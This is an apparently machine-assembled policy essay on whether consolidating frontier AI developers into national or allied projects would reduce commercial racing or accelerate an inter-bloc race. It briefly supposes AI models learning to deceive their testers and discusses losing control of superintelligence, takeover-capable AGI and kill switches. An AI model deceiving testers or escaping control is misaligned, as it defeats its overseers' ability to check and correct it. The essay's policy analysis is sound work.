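# Would merging AI developers into blocs slow the race or speed it up?

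## What it would mean to merge AI developers into blocs

A handful of companies in the United States and another handful in China train the most capable AI models. These companies, called frontier developers, compete with one another. One proposal is to merge them so that each bloc (a state, or a group of allied states, acting together against a rival group) has a single development effort, called a bloc-level project. For example, the United States and its allies might have one and China another. Consolidation is a broader term for any step that leaves a bloc with fewer independent frontier developers, whether companies merge or a government puts them under one command.

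Supporters expect consolidation to stop the companies inside a bloc from rushing one another, which would leave more time for safety work. Critics expect a project that pools the companies' chips, researchers and money to move faster than any company could alone, and to alarm the other bloc. Others would keep the companies separate but bind every developer in the bloc to a common rule that limits speed or risk.

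### What the developers compete for

AI developers compete most visibly for customers, who can move to whichever company has the better model. Capital matters as much, because training and data centres cost enormous sums and investors prefer to back whoever seems to be ahead. Developers also compete for scarce staff. Finally, every developer has a reason to want to be first. If AI systems come to do much of the research that produces their successors, a short lead over the next developer could grow into a long one.

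America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2 per cent of the country's economic output, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The paper presents a financial model of data centres in which time matters more than any other factor. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, so its owner should be willing to pay double the usual price of electricity to open a year sooner.

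Not all of that hurry comes from rivals, though. A company with no competitors would still lose money while its expensive chips sat waiting for a grid connection. Commercial racing is the part that rivals add, when companies in the same bloc move faster or less carefully than they would without competitors. For example, Google announced its first chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT and one day before Microsoft presented a chatbot for its own search engine. In Google's launch advertisement, Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong. Without competitors, Google would probably have taken longer and checked the answer.

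The inter-bloc race is the same pressure acting between blocs. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. (The Manhattan Project built the American atomic bomb during the Second World War.) The commission was concerned that China might get there first, not about anyone's market share. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy give the usual reasoning that whoever leads will shape who controls AI and what values it carries. On this reasoning, authoritarian governments would use a lead for repression and military dominance, and they are also more likely to hide failures, which makes a catastrophic accident more probable.

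Either of these pressures can persist without the other. If every American developer merged, commercial racing in the United States would end, but the race with China would continue. If the United States and China agreed on a truce, OpenAI and Google would still compete for the same customers.

### Forms of consolidation

Proposals to bring developers together range from an ordinary company merger to a state project with legal control over every large training run. They can be ranked by how much of the bloc they include, but those that include more don't always remove more rivalry. The proposals in the middle sound more ambitious than a merger, yet they do less to end competition.

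In a corporate merger, two companies become one and make all their decisions together, including what to train, when to release it, how many staff work on safety, and how to divide the chips. They stop competing with each other but still compete with everyone else, and the merged company may be a stronger competitor than either was before. Google carried out an internal merger of this kind in April 2023, when it combined its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. A merger between two of the leading companies would be a far bigger step and would have to pass review by the competition authorities.

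Shared compute means that several organisations use the same data centres, as they would in the European Union's planned "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres for AI. When the European Commission (2025) announced a fund to pay for the first of them, it described the scheme as "akin to a CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that European states run jointly, and promised access to all companies, "not just the biggest". ERA Portal Austria reported in *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) that the EU opened a call for up to seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion expected from private investors. Start-ups, established firms, universities and public authorities would all get time on the machines. The building of the centres and the allocation of hours would be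 joint, but each user would still decide what to train and when to sell it. Commercial rivalry would therefore continue, and may even increase, since firms that could never have afforded the hardware could now enter. Pooled compute goes further than the gigafactories do, because it puts the chips of several developers to work on one research programme.

A government stake makes the state a part-owner. How far it merges companies' decisions depends on the size of the stake and the votes attached to it. A holder of 5 per cent can collect a share of the profits but cannot set a release date. Companies with the same minority shareholder would go on competing unless the shareholder had enough power and interest to restrain them all. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raised the conflict between owning and regulating in the American case. A government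 that earns more when a company sells more has a reason to regulate it leniently.

A joint laboratory of allied states is one organisation set up by several governments, which together decide its budget, its research programme and how its results are used. It ends commercial rivalry if the governments close their existing national developers and move the staff and chips to the laboratory. If they leave those companies alone, the bloc has one more developer than before.

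The last form is a single project under state command. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines a version in which the United States government takes direct control of all AGI development. She takes no position on whether it should, or on how likely it is. A government might want such a project for security reasons. She cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models.

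In Hastings-Woodhouse's account, the government would not need to buy or seize any company. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct private industry for national defence, both by compelling companies to accept government contracts and by controlling the distribution of the materials, services and facilities the effort needs. A president could use the second power to reserve the necessary chips for the project, leaving nobody outside it with enough to train a frontier model. The companies would keep their names and shareholders, but frontier development outside the project would stop. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it is contested whether courts and Congress would allow this.

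In a project like that, every important decision is made jointly. She proposes a board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, that could approve or refuse the training of a new model or an expansion of what an existing system may do. Staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Commercial racing at the frontier would end because no rivals would remain within the bloc. Companies might still compete to sell products that run on the project's models, but that competition would be much milder and would not decide how fast the models themselves improve.

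### The position in December 2026

No bloc has merged its AI developers into a single project. The main American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, remain rivals, although leaders of several of them called for a slower pace during 2026. China's developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance, are also separate companies, and their best models trail the American ones by some months. Governments on the American side have announced many joint activities over the year, but almost none would merge developers.

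Government ownership has come closest to involving the companies themselves. On 5 June President Trump said that the United States might take direct stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, had made a similar case days before. OpenAI was reported in July to have offered the government a 5 per cent stake. Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. By the autumn Trump had narrowed the idea. In an interview published on 1 October, he said he would not nationalise the frontier laboratories, but when asked about taking shares he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). His model was the government's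 10 per cent holding in the chipmaker Intel, which he praised for the money it had made.

This is talk of an investment. Even if the government bought stakes in all three companies on the scale that OpenAI reportedly offered, they would remain separate, and OpenAI would have the same reasons as before to try to get ahead of Anthropic. In the same interview, Trump repeated that he opposes AI regulation, so it is hard to see the stakes as a quiet way to introduce joint safety rules.

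The Genesis Mission is a federal programme under the Department of Energy to use AI in science. It merges no frontier developers, though its name and size can make it sound like the start of a national AI project. Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it by July 2026 and had picked 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. Spreading money over that many projects is close to the opposite of putting everyone under one command.

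Pax Silica is an American-led alliance of states concerned with the supply chains behind AI. By late June it had 24 member countries, and 35 had endorsed a joint statement on AI, according to IANS (2026), in *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations*. In mid-November the United States, India and eight other countries also signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, according to Open Magazine, in *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. The signatories agreed to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour, the Deccan Chronicle reported in *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Pax Silica therefore strengthens the bloc by aligning governments against China over the supplies developers buy, but it leaves the developers themselves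 unchanged. It also has no mechanism for slowing AI development. IANS describes an American administration that sees AI as an economic driver rather than a technology to constrain.

*The Compute Coalition* similarly proposes that democracies pool their land, power generation, capital markets and supply chains to build data centres faster. It argues that not even the United States can build all of the infrastructure alone. Pooling would strengthen the democracies in the race between blocs, but it would leave just as many AI developers competing commercially.

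Europe has gone furthest towards a joint laboratory. On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, which combines public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the European Future AI Lab will have more than €1 billion in initial funding and should begin work in the second quarter of 2027. It will be non-profit, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026).

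The laboratory's computing power is less certain. *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a machine-written news summary from Le Fil IA, says that the laboratory will study new designs, such as models of the physical world, and will have 100 million hours of chip time a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running day and night. If the figure is right, this is a serious research facility, but the American technology companies will spend several hundred times its initial funding in 2026 alone.

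The founders of the new laboratory have not merged any frontier developers into it. Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known developer of large models, remains a separate business. In the same week, it joined Airbus, BMW and five other groups in a pledge to speed up AI development in Europe (Euronews, *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit*, 2026). If the new laboratory reaches the frontier, the American-allied side will have more frontier developers than it has now.

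### Two effects that a merger would have

Nobody has yet tried full consolidation, so the debate is about predicted effects. It is easily confused because a merger would change two things at once. It would change how much haste and risk each developer accepts because a rival might get there first. It would also change how much developers can do, since a merged project could pool their compute, researchers and unpublished findings. Supporters of merging talk mostly about the first change and critics mostly about the second, and both could be right about the part they describe.

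Whether a merger speeds up or slows development depends on how much it reduces effort and how much it raises capacity. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this. A project's pace is its effort multiplied by its capacity, and both equal 1 for the fastest company before the merger. If merging cuts effort by a fifth, because the commercial rivals are gone, and raises capacity by half, the pace becomes 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The merged project then advances 20 per cent faster than the leading company did, even though everyone in it feels less hurried. If effort falls by half instead, the pace is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and development slows by a quarter. The model leaves out care, which a project could improve at any speed. It also assumes that the other bloc doesn't react. A rival that saw the merger as a threat might speed up, and the merged project's effort might then not fall very far.

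## The case that merging developers ends commercial racing

Supporters of merging start from each developer's fear of losing ground to its rivals. A company that holds a model back for three months of extra safety tests may lose customers, investors and staff to a competitor that skips the tests. Its managers may sincerely want the tests and still cut them because they expect the competitor to go ahead regardless. If all of a bloc's developers belonged to one project, no domestic rival could take advantage of its caution. Its leaders could halt a training run, move researchers to safety work, share the same findings with every team and hold them all to one standard. 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026) told Chinese readers that once the opponents are gone, nobody has to worry that slowing down will let someone else overtake.

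People who make this argument usually add two others. A bloc would have fewer independent projects, and so fewer chances to build something disastrous. A merged project would also be further ahead of its nearest competitor than any company is today, so it could slow down more for safety work without losing first place.

### Four versions of the proposal

The simplest version circulated in the effective altruism movement in 2024. Under this proposal, the American government would forbid private companies to build AGI, encourage other countries to do the same, and hire the researchers who lost their jobs into one new agency. The agency's purpose would be to put everyone on the same team, not to police research. The reasoning is that AGI is a winner-takes-all contest, so companies put capability ahead of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. A single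 agency would have less to fear from competitors and could spend a larger share of its time on alignment. The proposal openly accepts that the agency would also be more capable than any of the companies it replaced.

Critics answered that a government could spend far more than the companies, and that a race between nations could become more hostile than one between firms, perhaps violent. They added that officials knew and cared less about the risk of human extinction than the leading companies did. Supporters replied that Washington could present the agency as a project for all of humanity, recruit from every country and commit publicly to how it would use AGI. That is hard to reconcile with American policy, whose main aim is to stay ahead of China.

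Some people want to nationalise the companies for reasons other than racing. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) objects that the "tech oligarchs" who own them are untrustworthy. His objection would apply equally to a single company with no competitors.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that the American government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, in something like a war effort. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expects the leading companies to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) and a coalition of democracies to form. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also calls the project the only sane option. He imagines a joint venture between the state, the AI companies and the cloud providers, similar to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing.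 A few hundred core researchers would work at a secure site, though not necessarily on the military payroll.

Safety is only one of Aschenbrenner's reasons. He thinks the threat of Chinese espionage alone would justify the project, and he does not want private chief executives to command what he expects to be the most powerful weapon ever. He warns that competition could push all the companies "to simply race through the intelligence explosion", a period when AI systems doing AI research make a decade of progress in a year. The West may want to "spend some of our lead" on safety problems, but its companies would have to coordinate to do so.

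Aschenbrenner's coalition would include Britain because DeepMind is there, Japan and South Korea because they help make chips, and NATO allies for their industry. He compares it to the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Other countries would receive a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. But he would end the race among American companies partly to win the race against China and other authoritarian powers, and he wants the project to use every chip it can find.

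Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a note that its author describes as work in progress, puts more weight on slowing down. It proposes a body modelled on Intelsat, the consortium of states that set up a global communications satellite system. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to the supply of chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> computing operations unless the project approved them, and the project would hire one or more companies to build AGI.

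The author wants this temporary monopoly because it would give "breathing space" during an intelligence explosion, when even a pause of a few months could be very valuable. AI systems could by then do much of the safety research themselves, so each month of delay would allow far more research than it would have earlier.

Forethought's design is also meant to prevent one country from using superintelligence to impose a dictatorship. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Every founder would have access to kill switches in the data centres. But starting a training run is not listed as a major decision, so the United States could continue training even if its partners wanted to wait, unless the project's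 safety policy forbade it or a partner was willing to use a kill switch. The draft treaty also invites China to join as a non-founding member, which would extend the project beyond a single bloc.

The fourth version needs no government. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that late AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. Companies could compete normally until then, and the number of rivals would fall when racing was most dangerous.

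OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was close enough and shared its values, and it would have strong commercial reasons to say no. The charter left the details to "case-by-case agreements". The promise to step aside may also have lapsed. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, pointed out that the company's new statement of principles does not mention it. In that statement, *Our principles*, chief executive Altman (2026) instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". He also promises to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few", which would be hard to reconcile with a merger between OpenAI and its rivals.

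Altman does not entirely reject a single project. Cassel, in *Sam Altman wonders*, quotes him as saying that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", although he may not think one likely. In November 2023, days after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to replace him and discussed merging the two companies. 新智元, citing Reuters, reports that Amodei turned down both proposals. Altman soon returned to run OpenAI.

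### Does rivalry make companies less careful?

All four versions assume that competition makes developers take risks they would otherwise avoid. The best documentary evidence comes from the companies' safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they will apply. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* added a clause under which the company "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

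As conditions for any adjustment, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". In a later post about its legal obligations, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

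Other developers have included similar reservations in their policies. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy allowed for lower safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

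These clauses permit a company to relax its safeguards, though they don't show that any company has done so. They show that the companies expect a rival's carelessness to put pressure on their own standards, which is what supporters of merging claim. The reasoning behind the clauses could also go wrong when several companies use it at once, because each may correctly judge that its own adjustment adds little to the danger, while the combined adjustments may add a lot.

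OpenAI's clause would still matter after a merger inside one bloc, because it applies to "another frontier AI developer", wherever that developer is. If every American company joined one project and kept this rule, a Chinese company could still trigger it by releasing a dangerous model without safeguards.

In October 2026 Altman described to employees three ways the industry might develop superintelligence safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. One, which he called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, was to merge the main laboratories or channel their research through one international body. He reportedly preferred an international inspectorate, but he also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all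 rivals* (2026). 虎嗅网's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026) observes that the companies are seriously discussing a limit on the pace of development, but none of them wants to slow down first.

Rivalry has also obstructed safety work that would have slowed developers very little. OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated an agreement to test each other's models but dropped it after reaching the contract stage. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, blames a structural trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. One failed deal is too little evidence for that conclusion, but the two teams would not have needed a contract inside a merged company.

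Some of the evidence is only about speed, and a company can move faster without being less careful, for example by hiring more people. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come later without the rivalry between the two companies. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames their split for a race towards ever more powerful models.

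There is evidence on the other side too. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and that Altman supported an essay in which Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Competition can also reward care, because businesses prefer reliable models and may leave a developer whose model causes a scandal for a safer one. Partly for this reason, Forethought's note says, its author has become more hesitant about an international project and now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

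Aschenbrenner answers that "at least some actors" will neglect safety even if most do not, and one careless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Commercial incentives also work best at correcting faults that customers notice. A bank will stop paying for a model that invents account balances, but it has much less reason to pay extra for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people. The premise that rivalry gives companies a reason to cut corners is therefore sound, but nobody has measured how much this has reduced safety.

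### One decision for the whole bloc

Separate companies can agree to pause, but each has to trust the others to keep the agreement. They may also face competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing on how much to produce. In his September essay, Amodei asked the American government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. A merged project would avoid both problems, since its managers could tell their own staff to pause.

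A government could order a pause without merging developers. Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation might work if AI develops slowly, but he doubts it would work in an intelligence explosion, when the situation could change every week and the evidence would be ambiguous. In his example, a project's tests show some warning signs about the next generation of models. Its leaders must decide whether to delay a training run by three months, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. A regulator used to writing standards over several years would be poorly suited to make that decision.

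This is a good argument for giving somebody the authority to decide quickly, but less clearly one for a merger, because a law could give an official emergency power over several companies. Aschenbrenner's example also shows why a project with the power to pause might not use it. He admits that he is "not confident" that a government project would be competent, but he trusts start-ups less.

Sharing safety findings is a more certain benefit of merging. If a team at one company discovers that a training method makes models deceive their testers, other companies may keep using it for months. In a merged project, the team could warn everyone the same day, and experienced safety researchers could move to whichever model worried them most. This would take some effort, since teams inside a single organisation can also compete and keep secrets.

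A single standard is riskier because a project that adopts a faulty test will apply it to every model it builds, whereas if companies use different methods, one may catch a mistake that the others have missed. Supporters can reply that a merged project could keep several research teams and invite outsiders to check their work. Forethought's version leaves room for more than one contractor. But the more independence the teams keep, the less the project benefits from a single standard.

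### Fewer chances to go wrong

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain one fatal ball. Some supporters of merging apply this to AGI, arguing that each independent project draws a system that may or may not be safe, so fewer projects mean fewer draws. If *n* projects each have an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For example, if each project had a hypothetical 5 per cent risk, five projects would carry a combined risk of about 23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single project.

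On these figures, a merged project could be four times as dangerous as any single company and still leave the bloc slightly safer. The argument is this strong only if the projects fail independently. American developers use similar chips and training methods, and often the same published research. If a flaw in those methods would make either all five systems dangerous or none of them, the total risk is 5 per cent however many projects there are, so merging them would not reduce it.

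It also matters whether risk is counted per company or per model, because a company can train many models and any of them might be the dangerous one. Suppose the merged project builds five systems, as the five companies would have done, each with an independent 5 per cent risk. The chance that at least one is dangerous is again about 23 per cent. If the project is more careful and halves the risk of each system, the total falls to about 12 per cent, but that improvement comes from the extra care rather than from having fewer developers. Supporters of merging can answer that one project would not need five competing systems. This is plausible for the most expensive training runs, which companies now duplicate because none of them can use a rival's model as a starting point.

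The urn comparison also assumes that one bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe, whatever the others do. If well-behaved AI systems could contain a dangerous one, having several developers might protect us. But if attack is much easier than defence, as it may be with engineered diseases, the good systems would not help much and the number of draws would matter a great deal.

Another version of the argument concerns control over copies of AGI. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* suggests that government control could dramatically reduce the spread of AGI capable of taking over, and so reduce the opportunities for misuse. It also warns that government control could put power in dangerous hands and make the race more hostile. There would then be fewer projects that could go wrong, but each would be riskier.

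### A longer lead to spend

A developer's lead over its nearest rival limits how long it can pause for safety work without falling behind. Suppose the best American company is one month ahead of the American runner-up and seven months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If it pauses, it loses first place after a month. If the two American companies merge, they can pause for almost seven months before the Chinese developer catches up, which is about six months longer, without any improvement in their technology.

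Pooled chips and staff might lengthen the lead further. This implies that a bloc should speed up early in order to slow down later, when AI systems are more dangerous and also more useful for safety research. This strategy only works if the project does eventually slow down and the other bloc does not speed up in response.

The two American companies would have the same six extra months without merging if both obeyed the same order to stop. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders proposed something similar in November 2026, when they called for laboratories to agree on limits and to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Supporters of merging would reply that a company under such an agreement can still prepare secretly for the day it ends, and that its rivals know this, whereas a merged project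 has no separate company waiting to restart.

Theft could erase the seven-month lead under either arrangement, because a trained model is a file and a rival that copies it catches up at once. Aschenbrenner's project would guard the file with vetted staff, secure sites and help from the intelligence services. One project would have fewer places to guard than five companies do, but it would also be a more valuable target, so China might try to break in earlier and with more resources than it would against any one company.

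## The case that merging developers speeds up AI and raises the stakes

Critics of merging mostly accept that companies inside one project would race one another less, but they worry about what the project would do with its new strength. It could run larger experiments than any company can, and a government could give it money and priority that investors would not. Politicians who had created it to beat a rival would find it hard to stop. The rival would probably build one too, and then two governments with armies would be competing instead of several companies.

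More chips and money would bring dangerous systems closer even if the rival did nothing. A project could, in principle, go fast at first and slow down later, but critics doubt that politics and the rival's reaction would allow it to slow down.

### More chips and more money

Suppose five companies each hold a fifth of a bloc's AI chips. The largest model any of them can train uses a fifth of the total, and the five repeat much of one another's work. A merged project could put all the chips on one training run. It could also train a model of the present size and spend the rest on experiments. Researchers usually try an idea on a small model first, and many ideas that work there fail on a large one, so a project with spare chips could test more ideas at a realistic size. Its teams would also learn which ideas had already failed elsewhere, which companies rarely tell each other. Pooling alone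 would bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year, according to Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*

The argument that merging would speed up AI by bringing in more money is weaker than it was. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American economic output and the Apollo moon programme about 0.8 per cent, which Berg and Ho convert to $122 billion and $244 billion a year in the 2025 economy. But the big American technology companies are already spending more than twice Apollo's share on computing clusters in 2026. Much of that hardware will serve customers rather than train new models, but an Apollo-sized budget no longer looks like something only a state could raise.

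Unlike investors, a government could still move the project to the front of the queue for turbines, transformers and chips, which are sometimes impossible to get quickly at any price. It could also keep paying when investors stopped. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) points out that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, when newer ones appear, so developers have little time to earn the money back. If investors lost patience, commercial development would slow down, but a state project with orders to stay ahead of China would carry on.

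### Who expects a national project to be faster

Some people want a national project because they expect it to be fast. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) listed a Manhattan Project-like programme first among the ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved. The commission's reasoning, given in the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), is that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, "will tip the balance of power in its favor".

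The commission asked Congress to authorise and fund multi-year contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX Rating", the top priority grade in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The recommendation includes no safety test and no conditions for slowing the programme down. Yet in the same chapter, the commission found that the United States already led in AI models and total computing power, and that it and like-minded countries led in advanced chips.

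Two of the commissioners, Michael Kuiken and Randall Schriver, explained the idea to Axios (2025). Kuiken said America should expect to be surprised at any time by how advanced China was. He accepted that there were risks "along the way" but would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese one. Schriver was not troubled by light regulation. He said he would worry more if the country were "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead". Schriver now chairs the commission and Kuiken is vice-chair, according to USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026).

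The commission did not ask the companies to merge, though. Kuiken described "contract vehicles with AI companies", and companies could compete for those contracts as they do for customers. The commission's programme might therefore speed up development without ending commercial racing, which would be a bad outcome for anyone who supports merging on safety grounds. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, also want American leadership in AGI but think the Manhattan Project is too narrow a model. They prefer Apollo, which they describe as an effort by the whole of society. Apollo was more open than the Manhattan Project, but it was also a race against a rival superpower.

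Other writers expect a fast project and fear it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a superintelligence developed in a race would come quickly, in secret and without public input. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy and that analysts have paid too little attention to the Manhattan Project framing. She notes that Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. In her view, the government needs "space and time" to deal with the threats from advanced AI, both of which a crash programme would reduce.

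People who disagree about whether faster AI development is desirable agree that a national project would bring it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because advocates have a reason to promise speed, critics have a reason to warn of it, and neither group has seen a merged AI project at work.

### Why a national project would be hard to pause

A company that delays a model answers to its board and investors, whereas a national project would answer to a president and a Congress who had funded it to stay ahead of China. Suppose its director asked for a six-month pause to study a warning sign. Intelligence agencies would report the shrinking lead every week, but if the pause prevented a disaster, nobody could point to it. An official who refused the request would face no consequences if no disaster followed.

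The politics of September 2026 give some idea of what the director would face. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Leavy (2026) attacked the proposal in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and praised President Trump's instincts on the subject. Trump had declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* as a sign of how far the idea of a race has taken hold in America.

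No developers had merged at that point, so mergers can't be the only reason that pauses are unpopular. But a merger would make the problem worse, because a slowdown at the country's only project would slow the whole country's AI development. Politicians can ignore a slowdown at one company among five because the others keep going. The merged project's budget would also depend on the same argument that opponents of the pause were using.

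The American project to build an atomic bomb is a partial precedent for a race that continues after its original rival is gone. Scientists urged the government to build the bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the project kept hurrying and tested its first bomb that July. The precedent is only partial because the war with Japan had given the project another purpose by then.

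Fear of a rival can speed up a race even when the rival is far behind. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles, but the lead turned out not to exist. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, compares this with the present claim that pacing American development would let China win, which he thinks misreads China's capabilities. If he is right, a national project could pause without letting China win, but its director would still have to convince people who believed the opposite.

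A pause might be possible. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, treats a slowdown as a serious option if China shows restraint in return. A secret project might also find it easier to pause than a public one, since voters and newspapers would not know about it. The argument about pauses therefore depends on how likely a pause is politically. It is much stronger against a project that exists to beat China than against merging itself.

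### From companies to states

A company that loses a race loses customers and may go bankrupt, but a state that expects to lose may fear for its survival, and it can respond in ways other than working faster. Katzke and Futerman build their case on this difference. For the sake of argument, they accept advocates of racing's assumptions that the first state with superintelligence could overpower every other military, including nuclear forces, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

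If both are true, a rival must see an American project as a mortal threat. It might steal the research to keep up, or attack the data centres and chip factories before the project could finish. Katzke and Futerman say that America could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rival had not grasped the importance of superintelligence, did not know how far the project had got, or believed it could win the race itself. They find none of these possibilities reassuring. A rival that doesn't grasp the importance of superintelligence isn't racing to build it, so America doesn't need to race either. The project is unlikely to stay secret, because its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements would reveal something so large. And a rival that expects to win must be close behind, which leaves no time to spare for safety.

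On these assumptions, a long lead would tempt the other side to attack, yet supporters of merging want a long lead so that the project has time to work on safety.

The same assumptions imply that the system would be harder to control. It could outclass every rival only if it improved extremely fast, which would leave its developers little time to work out how to control it. If they failed, they would lose control of something stronger than any army. Katzke and Futerman add that whoever ran the project would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens.

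They seem to dismiss the case of an unaware rival too quickly. A government might want superintelligence as insurance while its rival is still unaware, and could reasonably call that a race against time. The argument also won't persuade someone who expects AI to spread gradually through many economies, as electricity did, because then no state would gain a decisive advantage. But that person also lacks the main reason for a crash project.

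War could become more likely even if neither side gains a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles or aircraft, so two governments could each overrate their chances and fight a war that both would have avoided with better information. Even a groundless fear of a first strike could lead them to act quickly in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American national project meant to win a race with China might start that race.

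### Going faster now to go slower later

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh the reduced rivalry against these dangers in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They call the research note rough, and they updated it in March 2025. They expect a single project to reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside it could still race one another and regulation might have restrained separate companies anyway. A merger would also end some useful competition, since companies have reasons to look for faults in their rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

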